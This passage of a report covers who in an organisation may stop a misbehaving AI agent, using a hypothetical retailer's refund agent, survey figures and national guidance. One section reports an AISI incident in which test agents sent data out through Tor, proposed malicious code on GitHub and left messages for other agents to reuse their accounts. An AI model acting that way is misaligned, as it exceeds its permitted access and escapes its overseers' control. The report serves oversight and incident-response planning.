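The nuclear arrangement also covers some voluntary shutdowns. According to GAO, the owner of the Cooper plant in Nebraska shut it down in 1994 because of safety concerns and couldn't restart it without the NRC's approval. Requiring approval prevents an operator from restarting just because it is losing revenue. But it could also discourage other operators from shutting down voluntarily if they expect approval to take months.

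A similar rule could discourage the retailer's engineer from pressing the button, because even a five-minute pause would need a director's approval to end. She should be able to end a short pause herself if she finds the alert was false. After a real fault, the head of customer operations could restart the agent once somebody had recorded the cause and tested the repair, but he would have to ask the engineer first if she was available. If she objected, refunds would stay off until someone outside his department had heard them both and decided.

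## What makes the authority work in a live incident

ISACA (2026), an association for IT audit, governance, privacy and cybersecurity professionals, polled more than 3,400 of them around the world. In the poll, 56% didn't know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% thought it would take longer. Even a 60-minute delay would cost the retailer £9,600 in wrong refunds, at £160 a minute.

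ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. Another 39% didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process, according to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Adoption Outpaces Safety Policies, Leaving Organizations Exposed to Cyber Risk* puts the share of organisations with any sort of process at 20%, which presumably includes the 12%.

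ISACA also asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm. The most common answer was the board or executives (28%), followed by the chief information or technology officer (18%) and the chief information security officer (13%). A further 20% didn't know. But directors who are held responsible for harm afterwards may have no means of stopping it while it is happening.

ISACA (2026) published its European results separately. Of 681 respondents in February, 59% didn't know how quickly their organisation could halt a system, and 21% said it could do so within half an hour. When asked about responsibility, 38% named the board or an executive. These respondents seem to be part of the global sample, so their answers don't independently confirm the global figures.

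The poll measures what respondents know, which may differ from what their organisations can do. An auditor, for example, may not know how fast the engineers could stop a system. Several respondents may work for the same organisation, and people who answer a professional body's poll aren't a random sample. ISACA also sells AI courses and credentials, so it benefits from a worrying result. The 32% could be too optimistic, since most of them have probably never timed a stop. Still, it is a bad sign that so many people whose work includes checking controls can't describe this one.

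### Someone who answers and can log in

If an alert goes to "the platform team", everyone on the team may assume that a colleague is dealing with it. The retailer can prevent this by having, at all hours, one named person on duty and a named deputy who gets the alert if the first person doesn't answer. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC's August advice recommends making "named individuals or groups" responsible for agents in higher-risk uses. The bystander experiments suggest that naming a group is the weaker choice.

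A small retailer may be unable to afford a night rota. The NCSC suggests that organisations might at first run experiments only in office hours, then extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. The refund agent could take requests at any hour but pay refunds only between 8am and 6pm.

The person on duty also needs a login that works. Security agencies recommend short-lived credentials for agents, but a responder's emergency access shouldn't expire unnoticed or depend on the system that has failed. Facebook had the second problem on 4 October 2021, when a mistake during maintenance disconnected its data centres from one another and from the internet. Santosh Janardhan of Facebook explained in *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021) that the failure also broke many of the internal tools engineers would normally have used to fix it. The company had to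 send people to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down.

The retailer's engineer could be locked out in a similar way if she and the agent sign in through the same service and an attacker takes over that service. A separate emergency account would avoid this. Every use of that account should set off an alarm, because an attacker could steal it too.

### Knowing where the system runs

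An engineer can stop one copy of an agent and miss another she doesn't know about. At Knight Capital, one overlooked server was enough to start the faulty trading. According to Axios, powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there may be no single place to shut them off.

An inventory prevents this kind of mistake. For the refund agent, it would list the servers and cloud accounts it runs on, the model version, every login, the scheduled jobs, and the outside services that act on its instructions. It should also give the name and phone number of the person who can turn each one off.

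Unapproved tools make it hard to keep an inventory complete. In ISACA's poll, 90% of respondents believed that employees at their organisation used AI, but only 38% said the organisation had a formal, comprehensive AI policy. If a call-centre worker has connected her own AI assistant to the refund screen, the engineer won't find it in the inventory, and blocking the official agent won't affect it.

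### A stop small enough to use

An engineer will hesitate to stop an AI agent if her only switch turns off the whole customer-service system. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes a smaller stop, the "session quarantine" or soft pause, which suspends one troublesome conversation or queue of transactions without crashing the agent. Staff lift the quarantine once they correct the problem. If they can't correct it, they may be able to return the affected files or database to an earlier safe state. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends that organisations be able to review an agent's actions and reverse them where necessary.

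Much of the evidence for narrow stops comes from the damage broad ones do, as when Anthropic had to cut off its American users in June.

A fallback also makes the engineer's decision easier. The water utility's crews stopped work readily when they knew another crew would finish the job. The retailer's fallback might be six clerks who have agreed to process refunds on a Sunday and a queue that holds requests safely overnight. The clerks need recent practice with the refund screen and a written procedure. Some hospitals lacked such a procedure when their records systems failed.

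### Protection for the person who stops it

An engineer who expects to be penalized for every needless stop will wait for proof. With a threshold as low as 2.5%, many justified stops will turn out to be needless, so a manager who counts them against her in her annual review is punishing her for following the rule.

In a May 2026 blog post that New Business reprinted, the NCSC wrote that the people responsible for an agent should be "empowered and incentivised to intervene". Incentives go further than most policies, because a promise not to punish an engineer doesn't give her a reason to act. The retailer could do several things:

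- Judge each stop by what the engineer knew at the time.
- Charge the lost sales to a central budget instead of her team's.
- Review decisions to leave the agent running as carefully as decisions to stop it.
- Keep the manager whose product she stopped out of her appraisal.

None of this should protect sabotage, so the retailer still needs a record of who stopped what.

The law offers little help to an engineer at a retailer who turns off an AI system. California's SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models to retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, but it does not cover retailers or protect staff for turning a system off.

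There is some evidence from hospitals that people are more open where they feel safe. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson found that nursing units with more open leadership recorded higher rates of medication errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to report them. Her study was small, and reporting an error takes less nerve than shutting down a system that customers are using. The dismissals of safety researchers at OpenAI may have made people less willing to speak up.

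### Checking that the activity has ceased

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had to stop some of its own tests in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an alert on the morning of 28 July about data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that the agent had proposed malicious code to a public software project on GitHub. AISI stopped all related tests and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had terminated every run and isolated the machines.

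An hour is a reasonable time for a team that had to work out what was happening, although AISI had no customers who would suffer from such a broad stop. Detection was much slower. The agents' unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, three days before the alert, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test live.

Stopping the agents also didn't remove what they had left behind. One had posted public messages on GitHub that offered to collaborate with other agents and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used them. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove this material. Over the following hours and days, it also reviewed all 122 runs and found unsanctioned actions in ten.

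The retailer's engineer faces a smaller version of the same problem. The NCSC advises that stopping an agent's own process may not be enough to halt it, and that organisations should be able to cut its network access and its connection to the model. Even then, refunds the agent has already approved may go out. The engineer should check for them in the payment system instead of on the agent's dashboard, and consider the stop complete only when no refund has gone out for, say, five minutes.

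People outside the organisation can help check that an agent has stopped. The NCSC wants organisations to make it easy for others to trace an agent's activity back to its owner. A payment company that sees another refund after the stop would then know whom to call.

### What the standards and guidance leave open

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closest to describing pause authority in Manage 2.4 of its AI Risk Management Framework. As reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4*, the item states that an organisation should have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" an AI system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use. The organisation should also assign responsibilities for doing so and ensure that people understand them. Judging by ISACA's figures, many organisations would fall short on that last point.

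The trigger in Manage 2.4, behaviour inconsistent with a system's intended use, is broad. A refund agent that starts writing poems for customers would meet it, but wouldn't need urgent escalation to a director. NIST acknowledges in its explanatory text that such behaviour doesn't always increase risk. An organisation therefore has to decide which departures from intended use are serious enough to stop the system.

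Other items in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) support several of the conditions above:

| Item | What the organisation should have | What it means for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.6 | An inventory of its AI systems | A list of the places where the agent runs |
| Govern 2.1 | Documented roles and lines of communication | A rota, and an order in which to phone people |
| Govern 6.2 | A plan for failures in high-risk systems from third parties | Clerks who can take over if the developer's model fails |
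| Measure 2.6 | Safety metrics that include response times to failures | A record of how long a stop takes |

NIST also publishes a voluntary playbook of suggested actions. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a summary by the American privacy group EPIC, says the actions for Manage 2.4 include applying "protocols, resources, and metrics" to decisions about deactivation. NIST says the playbook is neither a checklist nor a set of steps to follow in full. The agency is revising the framework and plans to update the playbook afterwards. For now, an organisation can adopt both the framework and the playbook without writing down who may stop a system at night, how sure that person must be, or how quickly they must act.

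ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and organisations can hire outside auditors to certify that they comply. It requires top management to assign and communicate responsibilities and authorities for relevant roles, but each organisation decides which roles are relevant. It also calls for a way for staff to report concerns, and its guidance recommends protecting them from reprisals.

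NIST has published a table that matches its framework to the final draft of this standard. The table pairs NIST's item on inventories with ISO's guidance on data, tools, computing and human resources. A company could document all of those and still have no list of the logins its refund agent uses. A certificate is evidence that the company has a process for managing AI, but only weak evidence that an engineer could stop refunds within ten minutes.

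The NCSC's August advice is more practical. It recommends named people and an immediate halt. It also advises organisations to write down what an agent may and may not do, including "red lines" it must not cross, and to tell the agent when to stop and ask a person. When responding to incidents, they should treat agents' activity much like human users' activity, and they should protect the logs so that investigators can trust them. For the retailer, a red line might be any refund to a card that didn't pay for the item, so the engineer wouldn't have to debate whether a breach was serious.

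Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice is interim and that formal guidance will eventually replace it. The advice leaves the retailer to choose the people, the time limits and the evidence they need. Few official texts address who can stop an agent as directly as the NCSC's May post, which had asked organisations to decide, before connecting an agent to real systems, who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it.

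The guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies published in May is stricter about what agents should do, and recommends using them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A refund agent that moves money and sees customers' card details probably doesn't qualify. A retailer following this advice might let the agent suggest refunds and have a clerk approve each one. It would then have much less need for the authority to stop the agent, but would also lose most of the savings.

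### An authority table for the refund agent

If the retailer lets the agent pay refunds, it could put its rules on one page. The four levels below are one way to do this, with severity rising from left to right.

| | One doubtful refund | Several doubtful refunds | Harm beyond refunds | No safe repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may act alone** | Any call-centre worker | The on-call engineer or her deputy | The on-call engineer, her deputy or the incident commander | The head of customer operations |
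| **Time limit** | None, and the refund stays on hold | Five minutes to answer before the alert goes to the deputy; refunds switch off automatically after 15 | Act at once | End of the next working day, with the agent off until then |
| **Evidence needed** | A suspicion | At least one chance in 40 of a real fault | One unexplained action outside refunds | A fault that returns after a repair, or has no known cause |
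| **First action** | Hold that refund | Switch off refunds, keep the chat on and queue new requests | Block the agent's login and its connection to the model, and freeze outgoing payments | Give the work to staff |
| **Who is told** | The on-call engineer | The head of customer operations, the finance duty officer and the call centre | Those people, plus the security team, the payment company and the developer | The directors, the developer and customers |
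| **Who may restart** | The on-call engineer | The engineer after a false alarm; the head of customer operations after a real fault, once staff have tested the repair and he has asked whoever stopped it | The head of customer operations, with written agreement from the head of security | Nobody, without a new launch review |

Two holds for the same reason within 30 minutes count as several doubtful refunds and set off an alert. A breach of the cap on payments also sets off an alert. If whoever stopped the refunds objects to restarting them, refunds stay off until someone outside the head's department has decided.

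The table works only if the conditions above are met. If the agent and the stock system still shared a login, "Block the agent's login" would stop both. Somebody in finance also has to be on duty on a Saturday night, and the retailer may not discover that nobody is on duty then until it tries to fill in the table.

Suppose that on a Saturday night the agent starts sending one refund a minute, averaging £40, to a stranger's card. This is slower than the fault in earlier examples. Ordinary refunds add another £50 a minute, so the total is £450 in five minutes and £5,400 in an hour, which is too little to trigger either of the retailer's caps. The retailer hasn't yet built a check that compares each refund with the card that paid.

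1. **9:00 p.m.** The fault begins.
2. **9:12.** A customer phones because her confirmation shows a card number she doesn't recognise. The call-centre worker puts the refund on hold.
3. **9:15.** A colleague holds another refund for the same reason, and the alert goes to the on-call engineer. She doesn't hear it.
4. **9:20.** The alert goes to her deputy, who answers two minutes later.
5. **9:25.** He can't explain the card numbers, so he switches off refunds. By now the agent has issued 25 wrong ones, worth £1,000.
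6. **9:26.** He checks the payment system and sees that 10 of the wrong refunds are still waiting to go out. He has no power to freeze them, so he phones the finance duty officer.
7. **9:31.** She freezes outgoing refunds. Four of the ten have gone.
8. **9:36.** No refund has left for five minutes, and the deputy records the stop as complete.

The retailer has paid £680 to 17 strangers. The two holds saved £80 and the freeze saved £240. If the deputy had needed permission and spent 45 minutes finding someone to give it, he would have switched off refunds at 10:07 instead of 9:25. By then the agent would have issued another 42 wrong refunds, worth £1,680.

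After the alert, the two people on the rota took ten minutes between them to order the stop and another eleven to confirm it. Getting the payments frozen took five of those eleven minutes. The retailer could save those five minutes by letting the engineer and her deputy freeze refunds themselves, without giving them power over any other payments.

The evidence rule's threshold depends on what the fault and a needless stop would each cost. The threshold of one chance in 40 assumes that the fault costs £160 a minute and a needless stop costs £4. If the fault cost £40 a minute, the threshold would be one in ten. The deputy couldn't know the rate at first, so he was right to use the one-in-40 threshold. Two customers with the same complaint would have been enough evidence to meet either threshold.

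On Sunday morning, clerks start working through the queue while an engineer finds and repairs a corrupted table of card numbers. She tests the agent on 200 refunds to test cards, and the head of customer operations phones the deputy, who agrees to a restart. But the six frozen refunds still carry the wrong card numbers, so lifting the freeze would pay six more strangers. To avoid problems like this, Gulf News recommends checking unfinished transactions and scheduled work before a restart.

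### Timing a drill

A drill can reveal an expired login or an empty finance rota before a real fault does. The retailer could run one like this:

1. An organiser sends a few wrong refunds to test cards that the retailer owns, on a night that the people on call don't know about in advance. A director and the payment company do know, so that nobody calls the police.
2. The clock starts when the alert goes out.
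3. The organiser records when someone answers, when that person orders the stop, when the agent stops, and when the last refund leaves the payment system.
4. Somebody who isn't taking part checks the payment records to confirm the stop.
5. The clerks process a few requests by hand, and staff go through the steps for a restart.

The most important measure is the time from the alert to the confirmed stop. The retailer should look at its worst result as well as its typical one. If five drills take 12, 14, 15, 18 and 95 minutes, the median is a respectable 15 minutes, but at £160 a minute the slowest would have cost £15,200 in a real incident. The organiser should find out what delayed that drill, then repeat it with the same obstacle.

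A tabletop discussion is cheaper and is good for finding gaps in the rules, but it can't show whether a password works. A live drill might disrupt real customers, so the retailer might begin with a copy of the system.

Evidence from medicine suggests that practice can make an emergency response faster. *Retrospective Cohort Study of Diagnosis–Delivery Interval with Umbilical Cord Prolapse* (Siassakos et al., 2009) examines births in which the umbilical cord slips out ahead of the baby and staff have to deliver quickly. After a hospital in Bristol introduced regular team training, the median time from diagnosis to delivery fell from 25 minutes to 14.5. The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospital over the same years may have contributed to the improvement.

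In a larger trial, *Effect of Hands-On Interprofessional Simulation Training for Local Emergencies in Scotland*, Lenguerrand and colleagues (2020) introduced similar training across 12 Scottish maternity units in a random order. They found no effect on the share of babies born at term in poor condition. That outcome is harder to improve than response time, because most births involve no emergency that training could have changed. Still, the result suggests that a programme that worked in one committed hospital may not work everywhere.

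Written instructions also seem to help people under pressure. *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (Arriaga et al., 2013) tested 17 operating-room teams in 106 simulated crises. The teams missed 6% of the critical steps when they had checklists and 23% when they worked from memory. The trial can't show how teams behave with real patients, but the retailer's engineer would probably benefit from having the authority table beside her.

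Facebook's 2021 outage is a closer comparison, though it is only one case. The company had long run "storm" drills, in which it took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. Janardhan credited them with giving engineers the experience to restore services without causing further large failures. But Facebook had never rehearsed losing the entire network connecting its data centres, which is what happened in the outage. The retailer could therefore hold one drill in which the on-call engineer's usual login doesn't work.
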